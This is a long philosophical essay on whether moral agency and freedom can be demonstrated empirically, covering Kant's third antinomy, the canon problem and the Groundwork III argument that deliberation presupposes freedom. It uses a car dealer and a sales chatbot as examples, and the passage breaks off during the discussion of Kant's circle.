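# Whether moral agency can be demonstrated empirically, and Kant's claim that freedom is presupposed rather than observed

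## What is meant by moral agency, freedom and empirical proof

Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral reasons and to answer for what one does. People assume that others have it, and blame, gratitude and much of criminal law rest on that assumption. Philosophers disagree about what the capacity consists in, whether it requires free will, and whether observation could establish that anyone has it. On the last question, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that no experience can show a being to be free, yet anyone who decides what to do must take himself to be free. More recently, people have asked the same questions about computer systems that hold conversations and carry out tasks on their own.

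Suppose a used-car dealer knows that a car on her lot has a failing gearbox. A buyer asks about it. A lie would earn her two thousand dollars and nobody would find out, but she tells the truth. A rival dealership's sales chatbot has a record of the same fault in another car. When a customer asks about it, the chatbot also answers truthfully, at the same cost to its owner. Was either of them free to lie? One could repeat the situation with more money at stake, ask the dealer and the chatbot for their reasons, or record the activity in her brain and its processors. Whether any of these observations would show that either was free to lie depends on what "free" means and on what counts as showing it.

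### Agency, moral agency, free will and responsibility

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Free Will* separates causal from moral responsibility with the example of a falling branch that breaks a car window. The branch causes the damage, but nobody blames it. It is not even an agent, since an agent pursues goals based on how it takes the world to be. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit break agency down into three features, which Dai (2024) applies to AI in *Beyond Personhood*. An agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how those surroundings should be, and a capacity to process both and intervene when they don't match. These are modest requirements, which a simple robot (List and Pettit's standard example) and a cat stalking a bird both meet.

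A moral agent can act on moral reasons and be answerable for what it does. A cat is not a moral agent, because it cannot treat a bird's death as a reason against pouncing. Philosophers use the term loosely, though, and Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, counts eight things they have meant by it, including having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. At least some of these can occur without the others, and Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for the wrong.

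The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Philosophers have usually associated it with the freedom to do otherwise and with self-determination, meaning that the choice has its source in the person who makes it. Whether a moral agent needs free will is disputed. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work on machine ethics, argue that a machine could do the morally correct thing, and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without having free will or being responsible for anything. Anyone who accepts such a machine as a moral agent must also accept that moral agency does not require free will.

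Free will does not guarantee responsibility either. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allison decides to walk her dog, unaware that a blizzard has piled snow against her front door. She chooses freely but cannot carry out her choice, and it would be odd to hold her responsible for the dog's missed walk. If someone coerces her into stealing a car, she remains a moral agent but is not to blame for the theft.

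List and Pettit set three further conditions for responsibility. The agent must face a choice between a good and a bad option, have the understanding and evidence to judge them, and have the control to choose between them. The dealer seems to meet all three. Dai allows that one could argue a language model does too each time it produces text, but doubts that it has the relevant control over many kinds of harm. A system might represent moral judgments in great detail and still be unable to act on them.

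### Determinism and control

The oldest worry about control concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single possible future. If determinism is true, a complete description of the universe 100 million years ago, combined with all the laws of nature, entails everything that happens afterwards, including what the dealer said to her buyer. This doesn't imply that anyone could have predicted her answer, because nobody knows both the description and the laws, or could do the calculation. For the same reason, being surprised by a person or a chatbot is no evidence that determinism is false.

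Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume defended a classical version, in which freedom is the absence of external constraint. On this view, the dealer was free to lie because nothing external prevented her and she would have lied if she had wanted the money more.

Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out free will. They think the dealer must have been able to will differently, and not only that she would have acted differently if she had willed differently. Incompatibilism leaves open whether anyone has free will, since that depends partly on whether determinism is true. Most major early modern philosophers were compatibilists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kant among the clear exceptions.

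This disagreement affects what an experiment can test. An experimenter can at least begin to test the compatibilist's claim by increasing what the dealer stands to lose by being honest and watching whether her answer changes. The incompatibilist needs to know whether she could have lied given exactly the same past, which no experimenter can recreate.

### Two accounts of moral agency

Most of the recent argument about what moral agency requires comes from the debate over whether machines could have it. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, review that debate and find two rival accounts. On the standard account, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and usually also be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that agent. Deborah Johnson, a main defender of this account, holds that behaviour is an action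 only if the agent's own beliefs, desires and other mental states make up a reason for it and cause it. Those who require consciousness argue partly that a moral judge needs compassion and a felt grasp of what matters, and partly that blame is pointless if its target cannot feel shame or remorse. On the standard account, behaviour is only a sign of these capacities and mental states. The dealer's truthful answer suggests that she had a certain kind of reason, but the chatbot's identical answer may have had no such reason behind it.

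The functional account omits the inner conditions. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) start from the premise that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which one describes it, meaning which observable features one considers. At a given level, they require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus. An autonomous system can also change its state without a stimulus, which is a much weaker notion than Kant's autonomy, in which the will gives itself its own law. An adaptable system can change the rules by which its state changes.

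In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) uses a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 to show that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. The machine plays noughts and crosses and consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. The beads in each box stand for the possible moves, and the operator draws one at random to select the machine's move. After a loss the operator removes the bead drawn from each box used in that game, after a draw he duplicates it, and after a win he quadruplicates it. In time the machine stops losing. An observer who watches one game sees a system that is interactive and autonomous but never changes its way of playing. An observer who watches a whole tournament sees the play improve, so at that level the machine is adaptable and therefore an agent. But an observer who can look inside the boxes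 finds one fixed rule about beads, applied repeatedly, and at that level the machine is no longer an agent.

For Floridi, an agent is also a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. He imagines a hospital in which a camera records two agents, H and W. Both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures based on past treatments. H kills a patient, and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is software, but the recording does not reveal which. Floridi argues that if both were moral agents before we learned which was human, both are still moral agents afterwards.

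This account makes moral agency testable by definition. Every condition concerns something observable, so once people agree on a level, a long enough recording shows whether something qualifies. The dealer does, and the chatbot would too if it can change its state between messages and revise its rules from experience. Floridi deals with freedom just as briefly. He says artificial agents are non-deterministic systems that could have acted differently had they chosen differently, and he requires nothing more for freedom. An incompatibilist would say that this leaves out the harder question of whether they could have chosen differently with everything else the same.

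Critics think Floridi and Sanders's account leaves out what people wanted to know about moral agency. For Johnson, behaviour without mental states behind it has no moral quality, however closely it resembles human action. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue that anyone who looks from the designer's side at a system running on a table of rules it cannot modify will see that it is not a moral agent and that its designer remains responsible for what it does. Floridi himself concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent, so he holds it accountable but not responsible. Holding it accountable means treating it as the source of the harm and re-engineering it. Semler adds that anyone who revises a concept must give a reason for the revision. Otherwise, whether a chatbot is a moral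 agent depends only on which definition the speaker has picked.

Floridi and Sanders' reason is that nobody has direct access to the mental states of others. Tollon similarly argues in *Do others mind?* that requiring inner states runs into the problem of other minds, for humans as much as for machines. The premise is hard to deny, but having only behaviour to go on does not show that moral agency consists in behaviour, any more than a doctor's reliance on symptoms shows that a disease consists in them. Behdadi and Munthe describe a more modest response from Johansson, which keeps the old concept and treats anything that shows the usual signs as if it had the inner states. This is close to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. It may be a sensible policy, but it still treats behaviour as a sign of inner states and leaves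 open how good a sign it is.

### What it would take to demonstrate freedom

Demonstrating something empirically can mean three different things. The most demanding is observing the property itself, as a buyer sees that a car is red. A less demanding one is showing that the property best explains what one observes. In 1846 astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and their inference was good even before anyone had found Neptune with a telescope. Similarly, one might infer that the dealer cares about honesty because she told the truth when a lie was safe and profitable, which fear of discovery explains less well.

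The weakest demand is for evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable without settling it. Evidence does this when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the probability that the dealer answers truthfully is 0.9 if she cares about honesty and 0.6 if she only fears discovery, and an observer initially considers the two motives equally likely. After hearing a truthful answer, the observer should put the probability that she cares about honesty at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. The probability rises only because the two hypotheses make different predictions about her answer. If a free dealer and an unfree one were equally likely to tell the truth, her answer would not change the probability that she is free. An inference to the best explanation would then have to rely on something other than fit with observation, such as simplicity. Much of the dispute about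 testing for free will is about whether the hypothesis that someone is free predicts anything that its denial does not.

Presupposing something is different from all of these. A chess player deciding whether to move the bishop or the knight takes it for granted that both moves are open to her. She has not observed this or inferred it from her past games, but weighing the two moves would make no sense if she thought the matter already settled. The dealer is in the same position while she considers what to tell the buyer. A presupposition of this kind stays in place for as long as she deliberates, whatever the evidence. This is puzzling, because an activity might require an assumption that is false.

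Kant held that experience cannot show that we are free, but that we presuppose freedom when we deliberate. Both claims depend on a distinction he drew in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) between appearances and things in themselves. An appearance is an object as we can experience it, in space and time. The thing in itself is the same object as it is apart from the conditions of our experience. For Kant, knowledge requires both a concept and something given to the senses, so it extends only as far as possible experience. We can therefore think about things in themselves but cannot know them. He does not conclude that what lies beyond experience is unreal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics* points out that he does not claim to prove that the soul or God could not exist. The dealer's answer, as an event, is an appearance, and so are her upbringing,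 her mood and whatever went on in her brain. If she was free in the sense that interested Kant, able to begin a course of events that no earlier cause determined, that freedom belongs to her as she is in herself.

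## Why Kant held that no experience can show freedom

Kant thought the problem of free will left him no alternative to holding that the dealer's freedom cannot be observed, though this can look like a way of protecting it from refutation. He came to this view through the third of the four antinomies in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which is about freedom. An antinomy is a pair of opposed claims that both seem to have a sound proof.

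### The third antinomy

The thesis is that natural causes cannot account for everything that happens, so we must also assume a cause that acts freely. Kant argues for it by supposing the opposite, that there are only natural causes (A444–446/B472–474). Every event then follows by a rule from an earlier state. That state must itself have come about at some time, because if it had always existed, its effect would always have existed too. So it needs an earlier cause, which needs another, and so on without end, and the series of causes behind any event is never complete. But the law of nature, as Kant understands it, is that nothing happens without a sufficient cause. He concludes that the supposition contradicts itself, and that some cause must have transcendental freedom, the power to begin a series of events without anything earlier determining it.

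The weak step in Kant's proof is the move from "sufficient" to "complete". Someone who believes in an endless series can say that the dealer's answer had a sufficient cause in her state a moment before, that this state had a sufficient cause in the one before it, and so on. Every event then has a sufficient cause, even though the series has no first member. Kant's proof works only if a cause does not suffice until we have also accounted for all of its own causes. Kant himself was suspicious of that demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that human reason inevitably leads us to look for a final condition behind everything that has conditions, and that we go wrong when we assume such a condition exists.

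Even if the proof succeeds, it establishes only a first cause of the world as a whole. In a remark on the thesis, Kant argues that once we have admitted a power to begin a series of events, we may also attribute it to things within the world, including people. If he freely gets up from his chair, for example, his getting up comes after earlier events but does not result from them, and it begins a new series (A450/B478). This argument permits us to think of people as free but does not prove that they are.

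The antithesis is that there is no freedom and that everything happens according to laws of nature. If some cause had the power to begin a series of events, it would first be in a state of not yet acting. If its acting were a real beginning, nothing in that earlier state would be causally connected to it. That would break the rule by which we join events into a single experience. Kant's defender of the antithesis adds that without this rule we would lose most of our ability to tell experience from dreaming (A451/B479). For example, a buyer who remembers a dealer's lot as empty one moment and full of cars the next, with nothing in between to explain the change, will suspect that she dreamt it. The defender holds that transcendental freedom is "not to be met with in any experience" (A447/B475).

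Kant resolves the conflict by arguing that both sides may be right. Every event in time has an earlier cause, so the antithesis is true of appearances. But the same event may also have a ground outside time, which nothing can precede, so the thesis may be true of things in themselves. The two positions seemed incompatible only because both sides took appearances for things in themselves. If appearances were things in themselves, Kant says, we could not save freedom (A536/B564).

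At the end of the discussion, Kant says he has shown only that nature does not conflict with freedom, not that freedom is real or even possible (A558/B586). He can deny having shown that it is possible because an idea can be free of contradiction even if nothing could ever correspond to it. The idea of a perpetual motion machine, for example, contains no contradiction, yet nobody could build one. Beizaei (2024), in *Transcendental idealism and Kant's reconciliation of determinism and libertarianism*, describes the resolution as showing that freedom and natural necessity can exist together, not that they do. She borrows Marcus Willaschek's phrase "theoretically undecidable" to describe the question of whether they do.

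### The argument against observation

Kant's case against observing freedom uses the same materials as the antinomy. He never sets it out in one place, but it comes to this:

1. Experience presents only events and states in time, including a person's own thoughts and feelings as she observes them.
2. Every event in time follows from an earlier one according to a causal law.
3. A free cause would begin a series of events without any earlier cause determining it to do so.
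4. Therefore no experience can present a free cause (4:455, 4:459, 5:29, 5:48).

Kant argues in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that experience shows us only the law of appearances, and hence the mechanism of nature, which he calls "the direct opposite of freedom" (5:29).

Kant held that introspection cannot show freedom either. The dealer feels the pull of the money and then feels herself decide against it, and no outside observer has access to those feelings. But Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) claims that introspection, too, shows a person only as she appears to herself (4:451). Her feeling of deciding is one more event in time, with causes like any other. Kant does allow that we are aware of our own thinking in a way that does not come through the senses (A546/B574), but he denies that this awareness gives us an object we could investigate.

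Kant gives two reasons why we cannot infer the dealer's freedom from her conduct the way astronomers inferred Neptune from the orbit of Uranus. The first is that freedom explains nothing in the observable world, where we explain everything, including conduct, by natural causes. He remarks that nobody would have been so rash as to bring freedom into science if the moral law had not forced the idea on us (5:30). Neptune could explain the orbit of Uranus because it was the same kind of body and obeyed the same laws.

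Kant's second reason is that evidence from the world of the senses cannot make a claim about anything beyond it even slightly probable (*Critique of Judgement*, 1790, §90). He thinks of probability as a part of certainty, so incomplete evidence must be of the same kind as the evidence that would complete it. A few irregularities in an orbit can count as partial evidence because more observations could complete the proof. No number of observations of the dealer could prove anything about something outside time, so on this view none of them is even partial evidence.

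Few people now define probability that way, but comparing likelihoods, as with the dealer's two possible motives, does not help much either. To count a truthful answer in favour of freedom, an observer would need to know how likely a dealer with a free ground is to give that answer, and how likely a dealer without one is to give it. Kant holds that we cannot say why a ground outside time should produce these appearances and not others (A557/B585). If he is right, the observer has no likelihoods to compare.

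### Empirical and intelligible character

If the dealer's answer has both natural causes and a free ground, she has two characters. A character, for Kant, is the law by which a cause acts (A539/B567). Her empirical character is the pattern in her conduct, such as how she responds to money, to risk and to a trusting customer. We learn it by watching her, and together with her circumstances it accounts for everything she does. Her intelligible character is the ground of that pattern, and it belongs to her as she is in herself. It is not in time, so nothing precedes it and nothing in it changes. Nobody can perceive it, and we can think of it only through the empirical character, which Kant treats as its sign (A546/B574).

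Kant illustrates this with a malicious lie that has caused confusion in society (A554–555/B582–583). We look for its causes and find them in the liar's poor upbringing, bad company, shamelessness and thoughtlessness, and in the circumstances of the moment. We believe these causes determined the lie, but we still blame him, as though we could ignore his past and he had begun an entirely new series of events. Kant says the example is only an illustration. It would make a poor proof, because it shows how people blame, and they might be wrong to do so.

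In a footnote, Kant concludes that the real merit or guilt of actions remains hidden from us, even in our own case, because we can never tell how much of an action is due to freedom and how much to temperament or good fortune (A551/B579).

Kant grants that if we knew all of a person's motives, down to the smallest, and every outside circumstance that could affect those motives, we could calculate the person's future conduct as certainly "as a lunar or solar eclipse" and still maintain that the person is free (5:99). The calculation would start from the person's empirical character. But Kant thinks that if we could perceive the person as he is in himself, we would see that the whole chain of his actions depends on something that no earlier event determines. It follows that whether we can predict a person's actions is no evidence of whether he is free.

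Kant's view is harsh on people who behave so badly from childhood that others think them born villains. He holds that we are right to blame them as much as anyone else, because their unchanging conduct comes from bad principles they have freely adopted (5:99–100).

Saunders, in *The Problem of Transcendental Freedom*, agrees that Kant has made freedom safe from anything a scientist could discover, but thinks the drawbacks are too great. If freedom is outside space, time and experience, it is hard to see how it could affect what happens in experience or how we could know about it from experience. This is especially awkward for Kant, who thinks that freedom makes us moral agents, because the people we praise and blame are people we meet in experience.

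Beizaei raises a related difficulty about who is supposed to be free. Some interpreters take appearances and things in themselves to be two sets of objects, so that there are two dealers, one who talks to the buyer and another, outside time, who is free. But Kant insists, with good reason, that the same being is both free and subject to natural necessity. If there were two dealers, it would be unclear why we should blame the one on the lot for doing what the other decided. Other interpreters think there is only one dealer, who has two kinds of properties or can be considered in two ways. Beizaei argues that the standard forms of these readings don't make sense of Kant's solution either. She proposes that, where morality is concerned, the distinction is between the properties a thing has as an object of sensory awareness and those it has as an object of a purely intellectual awareness, which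 human beings lack.

Saunders and Beizaei question how Kant keeps freedom possible. One could agree with both and still think that nobody can observe freedom.

### Whether indeterministic physics undermines the argument

Science poses the most direct threat to the premise that every event follows from an earlier one by a causal law. Kant thought he had proved this premise, and that experience would be impossible without it (A189/B232). We can look over a house starting with the roof or the cellar, but when we watch a ship drift downstream, we have to see it upstream first. Kant argued that we can tell a sequence of events, like the ship's movement, from a mere sequence of perceptions only if we take the events to follow one another by a rule.

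Quantum mechanics, however, gives only probabilities for many individual events. It gives the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour, but on the standard interpretation nothing earlier determines when it will decay. *The quantum mechanics is a non-universal theory* (2013) quotes Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who concluded that Kant's arguments for the law of causality "no longer apply".

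Whether nature is indeterministic is still an open question. According to *Understanding quantum mechanics* (2020), everyone agrees that quantum mechanics limits what we can know, but nature may still be deterministic. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, for example, particles follow definite paths according to deterministic laws.

But if some events really have no determining cause, Kant's argument fails as it stands, because an experimenter could observe an event that nothing earlier determined. Such an event would still not show that anyone was free. *Against free will in the contemporary natural sciences* (2016) identifies a logical mistake in the reasoning that if determinism rules out free will, indeterminism must provide it. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) similarly concludes that indeterministic laws would defeat the argument that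 universal determinism makes free will an illusion, but would not supply free will. For compatibilists, a free action needs the right kind of cause. Libertarians, who believe that we have a free will that determinism would exclude, want the agent to be in control, and a random event in her brain does not give her control.

Kant had likewise written that exempting a person's actions from causal law would hand him over to "blind chance" (5:95). In the *Groundwork* he also rejects as absurd the idea of a free will that follows no law (4:446). He holds that a free will acts according to a law it gives itself.

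This suggests a way to repair the argument. Suppose an experimenter could put the dealer in exactly the same situation 1,000 times, and physics gave a truthful answer a probability of 0.7 each time. If the dealer told the truth about 700 times, her record would be what one expects from chance, and would not show whether she or chance had settled each answer. If she told the truth 900 times, the experimenter would have overwhelming evidence that the physics was wrong or incomplete and would look for the missing factor, but would need some reason besides the numbers to call that factor freedom.

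The repaired argument is weaker than the original, because it shows only that we could not tell a free cause from chance or from an undiscovered law. Kant wanted to show that no possible experience could present a free cause. The repaired argument also has less force against a philosopher who thinks that freedom simply is indeterminism at the right point in a person's deliberation. Such a philosopher would accept laboratory evidence of that indeterminism as evidence of freedom, though Kant would say that the experimenter had found luck.

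### Whether the argument depends on things in themselves

Many readers who find the rest of Kant's argument plausible cannot believe in things in themselves. They can still accept that experience never shows a free cause, because the defender of the antithesis reaches that conclusion using only the causal law and the definition of freedom. But these readers lose Kant's way of keeping freedom possible. If events in space and time are all there is, and a free cause cannot occur among them, then there are no free causes. Kant agrees that if things in themselves existed in time, we would have to reject freedom as a "vain and impossible conception" (5:95).

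Kant can say that no possible experience could include an uncaused event because he thinks that the causal order of experience comes from our own understanding. Someone who regards the causal law as a well-supported generalisation can say only that experience has not shown a free cause so far and probably won't.

A compatibilist can grant the whole argument and reply that it concerns the wrong kind of freedom. If the dealer is free when her answer comes from her own values and reasoning, then freedom has causes and we can gather evidence about it. Kant called this kind of reply a "wretched subterfuge" (5:96) because nobody has any power over the past. If past causes determined the dealer's answer, Kant thinks it makes no difference that the last few were her own thoughts. She would have only the freedom of a turnspit, which turns a roast by itself once someone has wound it up (5:97). The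 compatibilist will say that people, unlike turnspits, respond to reasons, and that responding to reasons is control. No observation will settle that disagreement, because the two sides can agree about everything the dealer does and thinks.

### The canon problem

Kant seems to contradict this in "The Canon of Pure Reason", a chapter near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he writes that practical freedom "can be proved through experience" (A802/B830). Practical freedom here is the will's ability to act on reasons and not only on the impulse of the moment. We have evidence of it whenever someone resists an attraction by thinking about what will help or harm her in the long run. A dealer who gives up two thousand dollars because a lie might drive away future customers has this kind of freedom. Kant raises the possibility that more remote causes determine her reasoning in turn,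 so that what we call freedom is really nature again. He sets it aside because it makes no difference to someone asking what she ought to do (A803/B831).

Taken alone, the passage says only that experience shows we have practical freedom, a modest kind that a compatibilist could also believe in, and it leaves open whether we have transcendental freedom. But Kant had said earlier in the book that we could not have practical freedom without transcendental freedom (A534/B562). Together, the two passages seem to give us a proof that he rejects, in which experience shows indirectly that we have transcendental freedom as well. Scholars call this conflict the canon problem.

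Some commentators conclude that Kant contradicted himself. Geismann (2020), in *On the Role of Freedom in Kant's (Moral) Philosophy*, lists Albert Schweitzer, Martial Guéroult, Bernard Carnois and Dieter Schönecker among them. A common explanation is that the *Critique of Pure Reason* is a patchwork, and that Kant wrote the Canon before he had worked out his mature view. But Geismann points out that Kant repeated both of the troublesome claims in later works, which would be strange if one of them were left over from an earlier view.

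Geismann finds no contradiction, and neither do Lewis White Beck, Henry Allison, Julio Esteves, Michael Wolff or Saša Josifović, although their reasons differ. Geismann's solution depends partly on a point of German grammar. Kant says that we know practical freedom through experience as "eine von den Naturursachen" (A803/B831). Most readers take this to mean "one of the natural causes", which makes practical freedom a part of nature, but the phrase could also mean "a freedom *from* natural causes". Geismann accepted the usual translation until Wolff persuaded him otherwise.

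He then separates two experiences that Kant might have in mind. One is the everyday experience of acting for reasons, which does not prove much, because a person's reason might only be arranging her desires, with natural causes behind every step. The other is a person's awareness that she ought to do something. From "I ought" she concludes "I can", and so learns that she is free by inferring it from the moral law, not by perceiving it.

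Willaschek had considered the same translation in 1992 and rejected it, arguing that nobody could recognise a freedom from natural causes through experience. The objection is serious if "experience" has its usual meaning in Kant. Defenders of consistency can avoid it by reading the word more widely here, to include a person's awareness of holding herself to a principle. But they then have to explain why Kant would use one of his most carefully defined terms so loosely.

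It seems simpler to say that "practical freedom" means more in the earlier passage than in the Canon. In the Canon it is an ability to resist impulses, which we can observe. In the earlier passage Kant is thinking of acts that ought to have happened and did not, and so of a will that natural causes had not already determined. Such a will requires transcendental freedom, but resisting an impulse does not show that a person has such a will. On this reading Kant used the term carelessly, but his doctrine is consistent. None of these solutions makes transcendental freedom observable. In the Canon Kant says that it seems contrary to "all possible experience" and that it "remains a problem" (A803/B831).

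In the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant divides what we can hold to be true into matters of opinion, fact and faith. He counts the existence of God and the immortality of the soul as matters of faith but, surprisingly, freedom as a matter of fact, the only idea of reason with that status. He says we can exhibit its reality through the practical laws of reason and, in accordance with them, "in actual actions, and, consequently, in experience" (5:468).

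Kant puts the practical laws before the actions, so this is not the plain reversal it appears to be. We begin with the moral law, conclude that anyone it binds is free, and then regard that person's actions as effects of freedom, rather than discovering freedom by watching the actions. Similarly, a guest at a wedding sees two people speak and sign their names, but has to know something about the law to see that they are now married. Kant adds that the proof is valid only from a practical point of view (5:474), that of someone deciding what to do. A person who already accepts that morality binds the dealer can therefore regard her truthful answer as an effect of freedom, but the answer gives a sceptic no reason to believe that she is free.

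## Why Kant held that anyone who acts must presuppose freedom

Although nobody can observe the dealer's freedom, Kant thought she has to assume it while she decides what to tell the buyer. In the last section of the *Groundwork*, he argued that this assumption is enough to place her under the moral law. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he started from the moral law instead and inferred freedom from it.

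The *Groundwork* argument has a poor reputation. Rauscher (2010), in *Freedom and reason in Groundwork III*, remarks that the section has near-legendary status as the murkiest of Kant's writings on ethics. Saunders, in *Some Hope for Kant's Groundwork III*, quotes Paul Guyer's verdict that Kant's attempt is one of the "most spectacular train wrecks" in Western philosophy, though he thinks some of it can be saved. The main line of the argument is short (4:446–448):

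1. A free will is a will under the moral law.
2. If a being can act only under the idea of freedom, the laws that would bind a free being also bind it.
3. Every rational being with a will can act only under the idea of freedom.
4. Therefore the moral law binds every rational being with a will.

### From a free will to the moral law

Kant defines a will as the kind of causality that living beings have if they are rational, and he calls it free if it can act without outside causes determining it (4:446). He counts a person's own desires among the outside causes, because they belong to nature. This defines a free will only by what is absent from it, so Kant also gives a positive account. He argues that every cause works according to a law, since calling one thing the cause of another means that the second follows from the first by a rule. A free will must therefore have a law too. If that law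 came from nature, something other than the will would determine it, so the will must be a law to itself, which Kant calls autonomy.

Kant argues that a will that gives itself a law must give itself the moral law. If the dealer instead adopted the rule of always making as much money as she can, Kant would say that the rule has a hold on her only because she wants money, so her desire would determine what she does. Korsgaard (2024) explains the general point with promises in *How We Can Be Free*. If we ought to promise only what we intend to do, and the reason is that God commands it, the rule binds only those who must obey God. A law that binds every rational being therefore cannot depend on a further law or on a desire. Once we remove all such conditions, Kant thinks, the law can require only that our maxims be fit to serve as laws for everyone. That is the categorical imperative, so he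 concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the ..." (4:447).

A will can be under the moral law without obeying it, but Kant's reasoning makes disobedience hard to understand. Mieth and Rosenthal (2006), in *Freedom Must be Presupposed as a Property of the Will*, point out that it lets the will follow either the laws of nature or the laws of reason, with no third position from which to choose between them. If the dealer lied, her desire for money would have determined her will, and it is unclear how she could then be free and deserve blame. Kant never quite settled this. He later wrote that people must make themselves good or evil by their own free choice (6:44). But he also refused to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law, while admitting that people often choose against it (6:226).

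Mieth and Rosenthal think that defining freedom as the capacity to follow reason, which a liar has but fails to use, only postpones the problem. Whether the dealer uses this capacity depends on her will, and we still don't know what makes her will free.

### Acting under the idea of freedom

So far, Kant has shown at most that the moral law binds anyone who is free. He cannot use experience to show that anyone is free. He has general reasons for thinking that experience never shows freedom, and facts about human nature would in any case cover only human beings, while he wants a result that holds for every rational being (4:447–448). He looks instead at what a person has to assume to make any judgement.

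Mieth and Rosenthal illustrate Kant's point with someone who judges a course of action to be best, then cancels the judgement by adding that he only says so because he had no breakfast. Other people can explain his opinion by his hunger, and he can explain his own past opinions the same way, but while he is making a judgement he has to take it to rest on reasons. In Kant's terms, reason cannot knowingly take direction from elsewhere, because the person would then be attributing the judgement to an impulse rather than to his reason (4:448).

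This applies equally to the dealer's judgement that the gearbox is failing and her judgement that she ought to mention it. Kant extends the argument from judgement to action by treating the will as reason applied to action. If a rational being must regard its reason as independent of impulses whenever it judges, it must also do so when it judges what to do. It therefore has to act under the idea of freedom.

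Kant's argument is about what a person can *knowingly* accept, so an impulse might still have settled the dealer's judgement without her noticing. Reath's *Autonomy and the Idea of Freedom* (2019) treats the idea of freedom as a standard that comes with judging, not as a theory about what causes our judgements. Anyone who makes a judgement takes herself to be applying the right standards correctly, with nothing else influencing her. If she discovers that she was biased, she is committed to reconsidering her judgement.

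### How the footnote avoids a theoretical proof

Kant explains in a footnote that he argues this way to avoid having to prove freedom theoretically. Even if nobody ever settles whether we are free, he says, the laws that would bind a free being also bind a being that can act only under the idea of its own freedom. This, he concludes, frees us from "the burden that presses on the theory" (4:448).

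Similarly, the judge and jury in a criminal trial must presume that the defendant is innocent, so during the trial he has all the rights of an innocent man, whether or not he committed the crime. Kant holds that a deliberating person likewise has all the obligations of a free being, and he calls such a person free "in a practical respect". Unlike a jury, which can give up its presumption when it reaches a verdict, the dealer will have to presuppose her freedom again the next time she makes a decision.

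Mieth and Rosenthal doubt that Kant can leave open the theoretical question of whether we are free. If only practical decisions presupposed freedom, a person could say, "I must regard myself as free when I decide, but perhaps I am not." But on Kant's argument all judgements presuppose freedom, including the judgement that perhaps one is not free. They conclude that the argument, if it works, should convince us that we are free, not merely that we must think so.

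Kant had already used this kind of argument two years before the *Groundwork*, in a review of a book by Johann Heinrich Schulz, who believed that natural causes determine all human actions. Kant objected that this turns human conduct into a "mere puppet show" and leaves us only to wait and see what decisions God will produce in us through natural causes. Nobody can live like that; if the dealer simply waited to find out what she was going to say, the buyer would get no answer. Even the most convinced fatalist, Kant wrote, must "always act as if he were free" (8:13–14). He added that Schulz assumed a freedom to think even while arguing for fatalism, because Schulz took himself to be judging on objective grounds that are always valid, and not merely as the causes acting on him at the time made him judge.

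Mieth and Rosenthal give a good reply on Schulz's behalf. His deliberation may be one of the natural causes of what he does, so he has no reason to stop deliberating and wait. Nature may also have made him able to recognise a good argument, in which case his judgement can rest on objective grounds and also have natural causes. Kant is right that a fatalist cannot forecast his own decision instead of making it, but this fact about deciding is compatible with fatalism.

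### What kind of freedom the argument reaches

The reply on Schulz's behalf also counts against the *Groundwork*. Mieth and Rosenthal distinguish five things that "freedom" might mean in that work: following the laws of reason, not being determined by the laws of nature, starting new causal chains, acting on self-given laws, and having genuinely open alternatives. In their view, Kant shows only that people who deliberate must take themselves to be following the laws of reason. They give the example of a pocket calculator, which follows the laws of mathematics and the laws of nature at once. A person might likewise reason correctly because her brain works in a certain way.

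This is a serious problem for Kant, because his argument that a free will is a will under the moral law starts from the idea of a will that no outside cause determines. If a deliberating person need not think of her will in that way, "free" means different things in the two premises, and the conclusion does not follow. Reath sees the same gap and two ways to close it. Kant could argue that judging does presuppose that nothing earlier has settled the outcome. Or he could drop that requirement from his concept of a free will and say that a will is free if it guides itself by its own standards. Reath thinks the second would be enough for Kant's purposes.

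It might be enough to save the argument for morality, but a compatibilist could then accept the whole argument, and Kant wanted a stronger conclusion. It also depends heavily on the claim that the moral law is one of reason's own standards. Mieth and Rosenthal think we have to endorse the laws of reason whenever we deliberate, and that Kant has therefore shown that we must accept the moral law. But a crooked dealer who reasons carefully about how to get the best price also endorses laws of reason, such as the laws of logic and the rule to choose effective means. Unless Kant's derivation of the categorical imperative works, nothing in her reasoning commits her to honesty.

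### The circle and the two standpoints

Kant himself suspected a different fault in the argument, "a kind of circle". We seem to assume that we are free so that we can think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then to think of ourselves as under moral laws because we have assumed that we are free (4:450). Freedom and giving oneself the law are both autonomy, so neither can be evidence for the other. Kant compares them to different fractions of equal value. Knowing that one half equals two quarters does not show whether half of a cake is left.

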